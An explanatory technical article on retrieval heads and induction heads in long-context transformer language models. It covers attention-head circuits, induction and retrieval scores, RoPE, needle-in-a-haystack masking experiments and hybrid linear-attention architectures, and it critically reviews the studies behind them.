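# Retrieval heads in long-context language models and their relation to induction heads

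## Attention heads, induction heads and rotary position embeddings

Retrieval heads are attention heads, small components of a transformer language model, that copy a requested passage from a long input into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a small set of them in every long-context model they tested and named them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They had induction heads in mind when they searched for retrieval heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had described induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Researchers still disagree about how closely the two are related. Some regard retrieval heads as induction heads that work over long distances, some as a separate kind that matches by meaning, and others as part of a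 larger group of copying heads.

### What an attention head computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer keeps a long vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the current position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. About two thirds of the parameters are in feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, which work on each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another.

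Several heads run side by side in each attention layer, and each adds its own result to the stream. Write $x_m$ for the residual vector at position $m$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_m = W_Q x_m$, a key $k_m = W_K x_m$ and a value $v_m = W_V x_m$. These are much shorter than $x_m$ itself, often 64 or 128 numbers against thousands. The attention that position $m$ pays to an earlier position $n$ is

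$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp(q_m^\top k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le m} \exp(q_m^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The sum stops at $m$ because the model cannot read ahead. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, so that what it adds to the stream at position $m$ is

$$\sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, W_O W_V\, x_n .$$

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weights and together determine where the head attends, so they form its matching side, or QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head passes on from an attended position and form its writing side, or OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In a model built only of attention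 layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits do all the remaining computation. The split also lets an experimenter disturb one side of a head and leave the other alone.

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing to match must still put its weight somewhere. Often it goes to the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. Value vectors at attention sinks tend to be small, so the head adds very little to the residual stream. An attention map can therefore show strong attention to a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

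### The induction circuit

A single layer of attention can copy tokens. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads had writing sides that mostly raised the probability of the token attended to. They tested this by checking whether the eigenvalues of the writing-side matrix were positive, which they acknowledge is an imperfect summary of copying. A head in a one-layer model can attend to a token only because of what that token is. It copies a word into places where the word plausibly fits, based on statistics learned in training, and has no access to how the text used the word earlier.

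Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again, as in [A][B] … [A]. B is then a useful guess for the next token. For a head at the second A to attend to B, the vector at B's position must contain something that matches A. Initially it represents only B, so two heads in different layers work together to make the match.

1. At B's position, a head in an earlier layer attends one place back and writes into B's vector a record of the token it finds there. This is a previous-token head. B's position now carries the mark "A came before", in a different part of the vector from B's own identity.
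2. When A occurs again, a head in a later layer forms a query from it. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the part of the vector where the previous-token head wrote. B's key therefore encodes A, the query matches it, and B gets most of the attention.
4. The writing side of the induction head copies B into the stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

The procedure relies on step 3, where the key at each position describes the token one place earlier. It should work for any tokens A and B, so Elhage and colleagues tested their account by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Although this text was unlike anything in the model's training data, the heads they had identified still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights. One part of an induction head's weights should match identical tokens,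 once the previous-token head has shifted the keys, and another part should copy the attended token. All the induction heads scored at the extreme end of the range on both measures.

The two-head circuit is the minimal version, and real models often add to it. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. Fixing it revealed that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also rely on a head that reads several tokens back, which would let them match more than a single token.

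Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner example in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward layers, to read a list of item–label pairs and give the label of one item shown again at the end. The task used only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so they could write out the weights as tables of which token or position attends to which. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before. The second layer matches the query against what the first retrieved, and the output matrix emits the token at the matching position. For an even simpler model, they proved under idealised assumptions about training that learning can move the weights along only 19 directions. In practice, three of these grew large, one for each operation described above. The model learned the circuit slightly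 faster when the other 16 were switched off during training.

That is about as complete a demonstration as interpretability research offers. It is also a demonstration on a model whose only task was induction.

### Two definitions

Large models do not allow this kind of reading of the weights. A head in the twentieth layer works on vectors to which nineteen layers of heads and feed-forward units have already contributed, and there are too many paths to multiply out. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the earlier work had been vague about what an induction head was, and defined one by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

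The term "induction head" has two meanings. It can refer to a mechanism, the circuit of a previous-token head and a matching head, which researchers have shown in two-layer models. It can also refer to a pattern of behaviour on artificial text, which researchers can measure in models of any size. Papers on models with billions of parameters usually use the term in the second sense, though many introduce it by describing the mechanism.

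A head that passes the behavioural test in a large model may well use the two-head circuit, but the test does not establish this. The score measures only where the head attended. The matching information there could have come from a previous-token head, a head reading several tokens back, or some feed-forward computation in between. To show the mechanism, an experimenter would have to remove the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys and show that the induction head then attends to the wrong positions.

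Random tokens also have no grammar or meaning, so repetition is the only regularity a head can use. A head that matches by topic or meaning in ordinary prose might fall back on literal repetition and pass the test. Another head that depends on context just as heavily might fail because random tokens contain nothing it can use. Olsson and colleagues report that the heads they identified also take part in quite abstract pattern completion, not just literal copying. They propose a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which an earlier pair A\*, B\* only has to resemble A and B to trigger the prediction. If they are right, induction heads can match by resemblance too, and are not clearly distinct from heads that search by meaning.

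"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction later in a text. The paper measures this improvement as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th, across 34 transformers and more than 50,000 trials in which a head was switched off. It rates the evidence for the claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

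### The induction score

Most studies turn the prefix-matching half of the behavioural definition into a single number per head. Take $N$ random tokens and repeat them once, so that the first copy fills positions 1 to $N$ and the second fills $N+1$ to $2N$. Token $i$ in the second copy is then the same as token $i-N$ in the first, and the token that followed it there stands at $i-N+1$. The induction score is the average attention to that place:

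$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{N<i<2N} a_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

If the five tokens A B C D E are written twice, the second B is token 7 and its earlier copy is token 2. The score counts the attention from token 7 to token 3, which is C. Papers index the attended token in different ways, and an off-by-one error changes what the formula measures. Attention to $i-N$ would identify echo heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token.

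*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used this form of the formula, with $N = 1{,}000$, on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. A head that spread its attention evenly over all preceding tokens would score about 0.0007. The reported averages over all heads range from 0.26 for Qwen to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral, with little spread between heads. Taken literally, this means the typical head in Mistral gave about half its attention to the induction target. That is hard to reconcile with the view that only a few heads specialize in induction, so the score is probably safer to use for ranking heads than as an absolute measure.

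The heads this ranking picks out do affect a model's predictions. Bajaj and colleagues showed each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model gave each word as the next token. They averaged over 5,000 shufflings to cancel out associations between particular words. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured the word that had followed the repeated one. The researchers then masked, or ablated, heads in order of induction score, switching them off to see which abilities were lost. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the successor word fell from 0.0042 with one head masked to 0.0002 with a hundred masked. In Mistral it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Masking a hundred random heads instead raised the probability in every model except base Gemma.

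In models of this size, removing the high-scoring heads weakens the preference for the next word, which suggests that these heads help cause it. Llama is a difficult case because it hardly showed the preference to begin with, so there was little to reduce. The experiment did not remove any previous-token heads, so it supports the behavioural definition but adds no evidence about the mechanism.

### Rotary position embeddings

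The attention formula above does not depend on word order, so rearranging the tokens leaves the products of their queries and keys unchanged. Early transformers added a position vector to each token's embedding to represent order. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating the queries and keys instead, a scheme they named rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models in which Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads all use RoPE.

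RoPE divides the $d$ numbers of a query into $d/2$ pairs, numbered from $i = 0$, and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $m$ it turns pair $i$ through the angle $m\theta_i$:

$$q'_{2i} = q_{2i}\cos(m\theta_i) - q_{2i+1}\sin(m\theta_i)$$

for the first number of the pair, and

$$q'_{2i+1} = q_{2i}\sin(m\theta_i) + q_{2i+1}\cos(m\theta_i)$$

for the second. The angle per token is $\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$, where $b$ is a constant.

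Keys get the same treatment at their own positions. Write $R_m$ for the whole set of rotations at position $m$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so for a query at $m$ and a key at $n$

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n\, k$$
$$\phantom{(R_m q)^\top (R_n k)} = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k .$$

The product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. Each pair of coordinates contributes a term $r_i \cos((m-n)\theta_i + \varphi_i)$ to the sum, where $r_i$ is the product of the two lengths and $\varphi_i$ is the angle from key to query before any rotation. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so it affects how a head matches queries to keys but has no direct effect on what the head writes.

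The constant $b$ is the base, which Su and colleagues set to 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever the base. Raising the base slows every other pair, and slows the last ones most. In a head with $d = 128$ and the original base, the last pair turns by roughly 0.0001 radians per token, so it takes tens of thousands of tokens to complete a full turn. Researchers call the fast-turning pairs a head's high-frequency dimensions and the slow ones its low-frequency dimensions.

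A previous-token head is easy to build from these parts. If its queries and keys contain a component that is the same for every token, training can set each $\varphi_i$ to $-\theta_i$. Every cosine then peaks at a distance of one, and the cosines of the fast pairs drop sharply on either side. An induction head, by contrast, has to match the two occurrences of A whatever the distance between them, which favours pairs that rotate very little over that distance.

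Su and colleagues considered the decay of the query-key product with distance a merit of RoPE, since far-apart words should usually have less to do with each other. But they only derived an upper bound on the product and plotted part of that bound falling over the first 250 tokens or so. The product for a particular head need not fall with the bound. If a head puts all its weight on the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions, and its query and key start out aligned, the product at a distance of 1,000 tokens is still above 99% of its original size.

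RoPE also rules out one alternative to the induction circuit. If a model adds position vectors to the residual stream, one head can copy the position of the earlier A, and a later head can attend to the next position. Elhage and colleagues call this family of methods pointer arithmetic and note that it requires position information in the stream. RoPE adds no position vectors to the stream, so the previous-token route is more likely in Llama and related models, but this does not show that their induction heads use it.

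### The needle test

Work on retrieval heads starts from a different task, the needle-in-a-haystack test, for which Greg Kamradt released code in November 2023 as *Needle In A Haystack* (gkamradt, 2023). The tester hides a short statement, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers, varying the length of the text and the depth of the needle. The original haystack was a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham, as Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts, and the needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues used this needle, among others, and scored each head by the share of needle tokens it copied. The plain test is now almost too easy to measure ability. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical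 Report* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval up to 128,000 tokens even for a model that compresses much of its context. The test also has a drawback for studying heads, because the question usually shares words with the needle. Once a model has begun its answer with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", a head that only performs literal induction could supply the rest. Later versions avoid this overlap. *VTCBench* (2025) describes one, NoLiMa, in which the question and needle have no words in common and the model has to connect them by meaning.

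## How retrieval heads were found and what removing them does

The needle test measures the performance of a whole model, so to test single heads with it, Wu and colleagues recorded where each head's attention fell while the model wrote its answer. Their preprint came out in April 2024, and they gave a talk on a revised version at ICLR 2025. Most of the experiments are the same in both, but the revision corrects a figure for how rare the heads are, adds a test on one more model, and softens a claim about which architectures can retrieve at all.

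### Counting copies

The model writes its answer one token at a time, always choosing the most probable token. At each step, Wu and colleagues find the input token that gets the most attention from a given head. They credit the head with a copy if

1. that token lies inside the needle, and
2. it is the same token that the model outputs at this step.

The model has not yet written the token when the head attends to it, so an echo head normally gets no credit.

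Write $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copied. The retrieval score of the head on one test is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine of them, it scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues built three test sets, each with a question, a needle and a haystack. They checked by hand that the model could not answer the question from what it already knew, and they chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text. For each set they used 20 input lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at 10 depths from the beginning of the text to the end, which gave 600 tests per model. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score over these tests is more than 0.1. This threshold is well above chance, since in an input of 50,000 tokens a head whose top position fell at random would hit the right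 token about once in 50,000 steps.

The ranking of the heads fluctuates over the first few tests and then settles. With Mistral 7B, raising the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change the result. The strongest heads can be identified with even less testing. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a copy of the documentation for the study's code, advises users without large GPUs to test only up to 5,000 tokens.

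The score counts only the token a head attends to most, so a head that gives 40% of its attention to the attention sink and 35% to the right needle token gets no credit, even though most of its output may come from the needle because the sink adds so little. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that a literal match captures where a head reads but not what it writes, and therefore misses heads that help a model answer in words other than the needle's. It instead measures how much each head's output raises the logit of the answer token. A head could also score well by attending to all the right tokens while hardly affecting the output. Attention scores alone cannot rule this out, so the evidence that these heads matter has to come from masking them.

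### How rare the heads are

Wu and colleagues scored eleven models from four families. The Llama models were Llama-2-7B, a version trained further to handle 80,000 tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model extended to 64,000 tokens. The Mistral models were Mistral-7B-v0.2, its instruction-tuned version, and Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. The Yi models were Yi-6B and two long-context versions with 6 and 34 billion parameters. The Qwen models were Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version.

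Between 45 and 73% of the heads in these models never copied a needle token. Another 25 to 52% scored above zero but no higher than 0.1, and 3 to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold. Only 0.1 to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

The preprint and the revision differ on the share of heads that score above 0.5. A caption in the preprint puts it at less than 5%, and the revised caption at less than 1%. The published head scores support the revision. For the 80,000-token version of Llama-2-7B, the ten highest scores listed by Ecosyste.ms are 0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40. Six are above 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). About 33 heads, or 3.2%, pass the threshold of 0.1. The revised caption still describes all 3.2% as retrieving more than half the time, which cannot be right. The top ten heads are in layers 6 to 21, so the strongest copying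 happens in the middle of the network.

An average of 0.1 can come about in different ways. One head might copy the whole needle in a tenth of the tests and nothing in the rest, while another copies a single token out of ten every time. Wu and colleagues tell them apart by activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K have a frequency of 1. (The preprint's introduction gives 13 for Llama, but its abstract and results give 12.)

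According to the abstract, these twelve heads always attend to the required information. This somewhat overstates what some of them do. Only ten heads in the model score 0.40 or more, so at least two of the twelve copy no more than about 40% of the needle on average, though they copy some of it in every test. The tests also used only three needles, each in 200 combinations of length and depth.

### What "universal" means

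Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads universal, meaning that every model they tested has some and that the share stays around 5% from 6 billion parameters to 34 billion. The claim doesn't extend to the heads' positions, so the strongest head in Llama-2-7B-80K, head 19 of layer 16, need not have a counterpart at a matching position in Mistral or Qwen. When they compared scores head by head across families, they found almost no correlation: 0.001 between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, −0.02 between Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, and 0.04 between Qwen and Mistral.

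They attribute the lack of correlation to differences in pretraining, but it is weak evidence that the heads themselves differ, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights would not change the model's behaviour. Two models trained from different random starting weights could therefore have retrieval heads that work identically and still show a correlation near zero. Testing whether Llama's heads resemble Mistral's would require comparing what the heads do. Only models derived from the same base share a numbering, and for those the correlations exceed 0.8.

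Part of the finding also follows from the choice of models. Wu and colleagues claim universality only for models that can recite a passage from a long input. Such a model has to get the needle's tokens into its answer, and only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so some heads had to attend to the needle. It was less predictable that so few heads would do most of the retrieval, or that the share of such heads would be so similar in models with different training and very different numbers of heads.

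### Masking the heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these heads by masking them in order of retrieval score, strongest first, and comparing the results with masking the same number of random heads from outside the retrieval set. They used new needles and scored each answer by how much of the needle's main content it contained. On inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Detection had stopped at 50,000 tokens, so the heads it identified evidently still work at twice that length.

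Mixtral and Yi-6B-200K behaved similarly. All three models scored below 50 once 50 retrieval heads were turned off (about 5% of all attention heads in a model of Llama's size). Turning off random heads had a much smaller effect.

Two details of the method affect how much this proves. The code masks a head either in the attention matrix or, with a faster attention routine, by masking its query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, all the head's query-key products become equal, and it still outputs an average of everything in the input. The same happens to the random heads, so this cannot explain the gap, but it may add to the damage in both cases. The random heads are also a weak control, because many of them may attend mostly to the attention sink during a needle test and contribute almost nothing. Random heads from the same layers, or heads equally active on some other task, would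 have been a stricter control. Even so, a gap of 31 points from masking 2% of the heads is hard to attribute to the choice of control.

The models made three kinds of error.

- In incomplete retrieval, the model gives part of the needle. Asked about San Francisco, it recommends Dolores Park on a sunny day and leaves out the sandwich.
- In hallucination, it makes something up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.
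- In wrong extraction, it copies something irrelevant from the haystack.

Masking the retrieval heads that score above 0.4, roughly the top ten in Llama-2-7B-80K, first leads to incomplete answers. The weaker heads that remain still recover fragments of the needle. As more of these are masked, the model mostly makes up answers. Models can also extract the wrong information with no heads masked, when their retrieval heads are active but attend to the wrong part of the text.

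When the model hallucinates, its retrieval heads put most of their attention on the attention sink. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model invents an answer because these heads failed to retrieve the fact. The observation fits that account, but the causation could also run the other way. Once the model has begun to write "Golden Gate", no token in the needle continues the phrase, so a copying head has nothing to match. Retrieval scores cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a head's score rises only when the model outputs a needle token. Retrieval heads will therefore count as "inactive" when the model gives a wrong answer, whatever caused the mistake. The causal evidence comes from masking experiments, which disable the heads before the model starts writing.

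Wu and colleagues also conclude that retrieval heads affect factuality but not fluency. For example, a masked model that recommends the beach instead of the sandwich gives the wrong answer in fluent English. However, examples in their appendix suggest that masking many retrieval heads can damage more than factuality. With 100 retrieval heads masked, a model asked about an invented desert answered with gnomes, a "Derva cavern region" and something called "D Vixen". Asked to paraphrase a sentence about a murmuring forest, it produced "murmurous shapes say colossal tales". With 100 random heads masked instead, the answers were sensible. These are a few chosen examples rather than a measurement.

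### Document questions and written reasoning

The other tests all use Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. To test question answering on documents, Wu and colleagues took paragraphs from news articles recent enough that the model would not already know the answers, and had GPT-4 write a question and an answer from each. They also ran the existing benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and MuSiQue (questions that each require several facts). They ran each benchmark twice, once letting the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) and once asking for the answer alone.

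| Test | Nothing masked | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
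| MuSiQue, chain of thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

The scores for news questions and MuSiQue are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

The news questions give the clearest result, because masking random heads did no harm there. The paper reports losses of 9.2% and 23.1%, but these are differences in F1 points from the runs with random heads masked. Compared with the intact model, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the score by about 15%, and masking 100 lowered it by 42%. The larger drop can't be attributed to retrieval heads alone. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and no tested model had more than about 6% of its heads above the threshold, so the 100 masked heads must include about 40 that the study does not count as retrieval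 heads.

Masking retrieval heads also hurt chain-of-thought reasoning. On GSM8K, the score fell from 45.1 to 22.1 with 50 retrieval heads masked, and to 2.0 with 100. Wu and colleagues explain that a model reasoning in writing has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. In one of their examples, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The masked model wrote that he ran one sprint in each of six sessions, and answered 360 metres instead of 540. In another problem, it left out the price of some shoes, but it also multiplied $16.50 by three and got $59.10, which is an arithmetic error rather than a retrieval failure.

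Masking 100 random heads also more than halved the GSM8K score, to 21.3. Long chains of reasoning seem fragile in general, and losing any 100 heads would cause part of the damage. The damage specific to retrieval heads is the difference between masking them and masking random heads, which was 12 points at 50 heads and 19 at 100. MuSiQue scores were low to begin with and changed by only a couple of points.

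The comparison with answer-only prompting is meant to show that a model doesn't need retrieval heads to answer from stored knowledge, which Wu and colleagues suggest is in the feed-forward layers. Of the three benchmarks, only MMLU supports this conclusion. Without written reasoning, the intact model solved only 2.5% of the GSM8K problems, so masking heads could hardly lower its score. On MMLU, also without written reasoning, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the score from 57.0 to 54.0, no more than masking 100 random heads did. With chain of thought, masking the same retrieval heads lowered the MMLU score to 24.8, about what guessing among four options would give.

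With its retrieval heads masked, the model still scores 54 on MMLU, so it must be able to read the question and tell the four options apart. It seems to lose the ability to write out details from the input in the right place, which a one-letter answer hardly requires.

### Does retrieval need full attention?

With full attention, every head can read the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the KV cache grows with the input. Wu and colleagues report that in Llama-2-7B it takes less than 1 GB for 2,000 tokens and more than 50 GB for 100,000. More efficient designs limit this access. In sliding-window attention, a head reads only the most recent tokens, typically a few thousand. Linear attention and state-space models, including the widely used Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. Hybrid models combine such layers with some full-attention layers.

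In the preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no linear-attention or state-space model that passed the needle test, and that full attention "might be a must". They then called their results strong evidence that it is. They argued that a retrieval head needs the full KV cache because it must be able to copy from anywhere in the context. As an example, they noted that the first version of Mistral used a sliding window and failed the needle test, while the second used full attention and passed. However, the two versions may differ in other ways too. The conference version of the paper is more careful. It describes full attention as crucial, notes that many of the more efficient architectures perform poorly, and adds a test on the hybrid model Jamba, where masking retrieval heads hurt the needle score more than masking random ones.

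Models released since then show that a transformer does not need full attention in every layer. The models in *MiniMax-01* (2025) use a form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. They scored 95.7 on the needle test with 1 billion parameters and 98.0 with 3 billion. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) describes converting Qwen2.5-3B to a hybrid that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. The hybrid retrieved almost perfectly up to 65,536 tokens, but at 131,072 its retrieval declined more than the original model's. In the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report*, a linear hybrid beat full attention on a version of the test with several queries, 99.38 to 95.62. Large models now routinely use such mixtures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) counts 7 full-attention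 layers out of 27 in Kimi Linear and one in four in Qwen3.5.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports that long-context recall improves sharply once a model has a few full-attention layers, while its general ability to predict text depends much less on their number.

A weaker form of the claim, that at least some heads need access to the whole input, has held up better. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all the attention in Jamba-Mini-1.6 and in two RecurrentGemma models, which combine recurrent layers with sliding-window attention. Needle accuracy fell to zero in all three, and repeating the text and the question in the prompt did not restore it. The smaller RecurrentGemma's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7% when they removed its attention to the needle during answer generation, and rose to 85.7% when they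 instead removed its attention to everything else.

They also report that 15% of the heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval, which in Jamba means 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. But they also say that Jamba's accuracy begins to decline once fewer than 27 heads per layer remain.

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) masked each head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy the model lost at looking up values in a list. They kept the top 10 of 512 heads unchanged, replaced the rest with state-space components, and trained the result to imitate the original. The converted model looked up 13.2% of the values correctly with no attention heads, 90% with five and 99% with ten. On a group of tasks that depend on the input, ten heads recovered 95% of the original's average score, while scores on general knowledge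 hardly changed however many heads they kept. Ten heads is 2% of the total, compared with the 3 to 6% that pass Wu and colleagues' threshold, but Bick and colleagues select heads differently, by how much harm removing them does. Their set includes heads that never attend to distant tokens and only gather a key and its value into one nearby token, where another head can retrieve them.

In direct comparisons, models without any full attention still do poorly on long inputs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compares 3-billion-parameter models, trained on inputs of 128,000 tokens, on a simple needle test in which the model must retrieve a pass-key. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 0.99, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet both scored 0.07. Gated DeltaNet scored 1.00 at 8,000 tokens, then 0.50, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.07 as the input doubled each time. A model that could find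 the pass-key only within roughly the last 8,000 tokens would produce these scores.

The preprint's statement that no such model passes is out of date at shorter lengths. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained purely linear models with 8 billion parameters on inputs of 4,000 tokens, and two of them found a single needle every time in inputs of 8,000. He cautions against reading much into this, because the needle was a sentence about a "special magic number", so unlike the surrounding text that a model is likely to retain it. When he scattered the birth years of five people through 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and asked for one of them, the best linear model of that size got 68.2% right, against more than 97% for the transformers. The linear models had ample memory for five names and years, so he thinks they are slow to learn the skill rather than unable to store the facts.

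Keeping a few full-attention layers does not guarantee good retrieval either. When MiniMax's researchers kept full attention in one layer of every eight and replaced linear attention with sliding windows in the other seven, needle scores were between 25.7 and 57.9. The hybrid of windows and full attention in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* fell from 0.88 at 32,000 tokens to 0.21 at 128,000. MiniMax (2026) later went back to full attention in all 62 layers of its M2 model, after trying many sliding-window hybrids, adjusting RoPE settings and examining induction and retrieval heads. In its published comparison, the hybrid and full attention both scored 99 on multi-query needles at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the hybrid scored 93 and full attention 99. The gap was larger, 72 against 90, on a test of finding the most common words in a long list. MiniMax also gave practical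 reasons, such as immature software for linear attention, and reported that its earlier linear hybrids had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

In all these hybrids, the full-attention layers could reach the needle, so lack of access did not cause the failures. A head also needs a query that matches the information it should retrieve, and other layers have to prepare that query. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, traced this process in Qwen3.5-9B with prompts that listed eight pairs of words and asked for the partner of one. The model abruptly became able to answer at a single full-attention layer, which formed its query from a vector supplied by the three linear layers just before it. When Zeng and colleagues took the output of those three layers at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt that asked about a different word,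 the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. When they removed the model's first three linear layers and kept every full-attention layer, accuracy fell to 1%. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that the recurrent layers of a hybrid contribute nothing to retrieval is therefore wrong, at least for Qwen3.5.

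## The view that retrieval heads are induction heads working over long distances

A retrieval head needs a query that matches the passage it should copy. The simplest account is that the query comes from the words the model has just written, as it does in an induction head. The definition of an induction head doesn't limit how far back the match may be. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads will tend to repeat whole sequences, so that given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they promote "sat on the mat". On this view, reciting a needle is the same behaviour, with 50,000 tokens of other text between the original and the copy.

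Wu and colleagues find induction heads similar to retrieval heads only "at a certain level". Both search for information and repeat it, but they distinguish induction heads by associating them with inferring a program from the input. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) calls the two "related but distinct", partly because an induction head responds to local repetition. But the definition of an induction head doesn't require the repetition to be local. The association with locality may only reflect the short inputs, around 512 tokens, on which Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning.

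### Copying a needle token by token

Suppose the needle contains "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model's answer so far ends with "eat".

| Last token written | Induction head attends to | Echo head attends to | Model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | a | eat | a |
| a | sandwich | a | sandwich |
| sandwich | in | sandwich | in |
| in | Dolores | in | Dolores |
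| Dolores | Park | Dolores | Park |

The induction head meets both conditions of the retrieval score in every row. After "a", for example, it attends to "sandwich" in the needle, and the model writes "sandwich". The echo head also attends to the needle, but to the word the model has already written, so its score is zero.

An induction head that followed a ten-token needle in this way would miss only the first token, which has no earlier needle token to match. It would score 0.9, close to the two strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K. We therefore cannot tell from a high retrieval score alone whether a head is a long-distance induction head or one that searches by meaning.

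In the row for "in", the last token alone does not determine which token to copy, because "in" appears twice in the full needle, which begins "the best thing to do in San Francisco", and many more times in the haystack. A head that matched only "in" would not favor "Dolores" over "San", but one that matched the last two tokens, "sandwich in", would. The definition allows for this, since Olsson and colleagues describe matching "the current and/or recent tokens" and note that more complex matching can compare several preceding tokens.

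Wu and colleagues observed that some heads copied the whole San Francisco needle while others copied only a phrase, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores park", which fits the view less well. An induction rule that works for any tokens A and B should treat all phrases alike. Heads might still differ in which phrases they copy if they need matches of different lengths, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

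### Longer matches in ordinary prose

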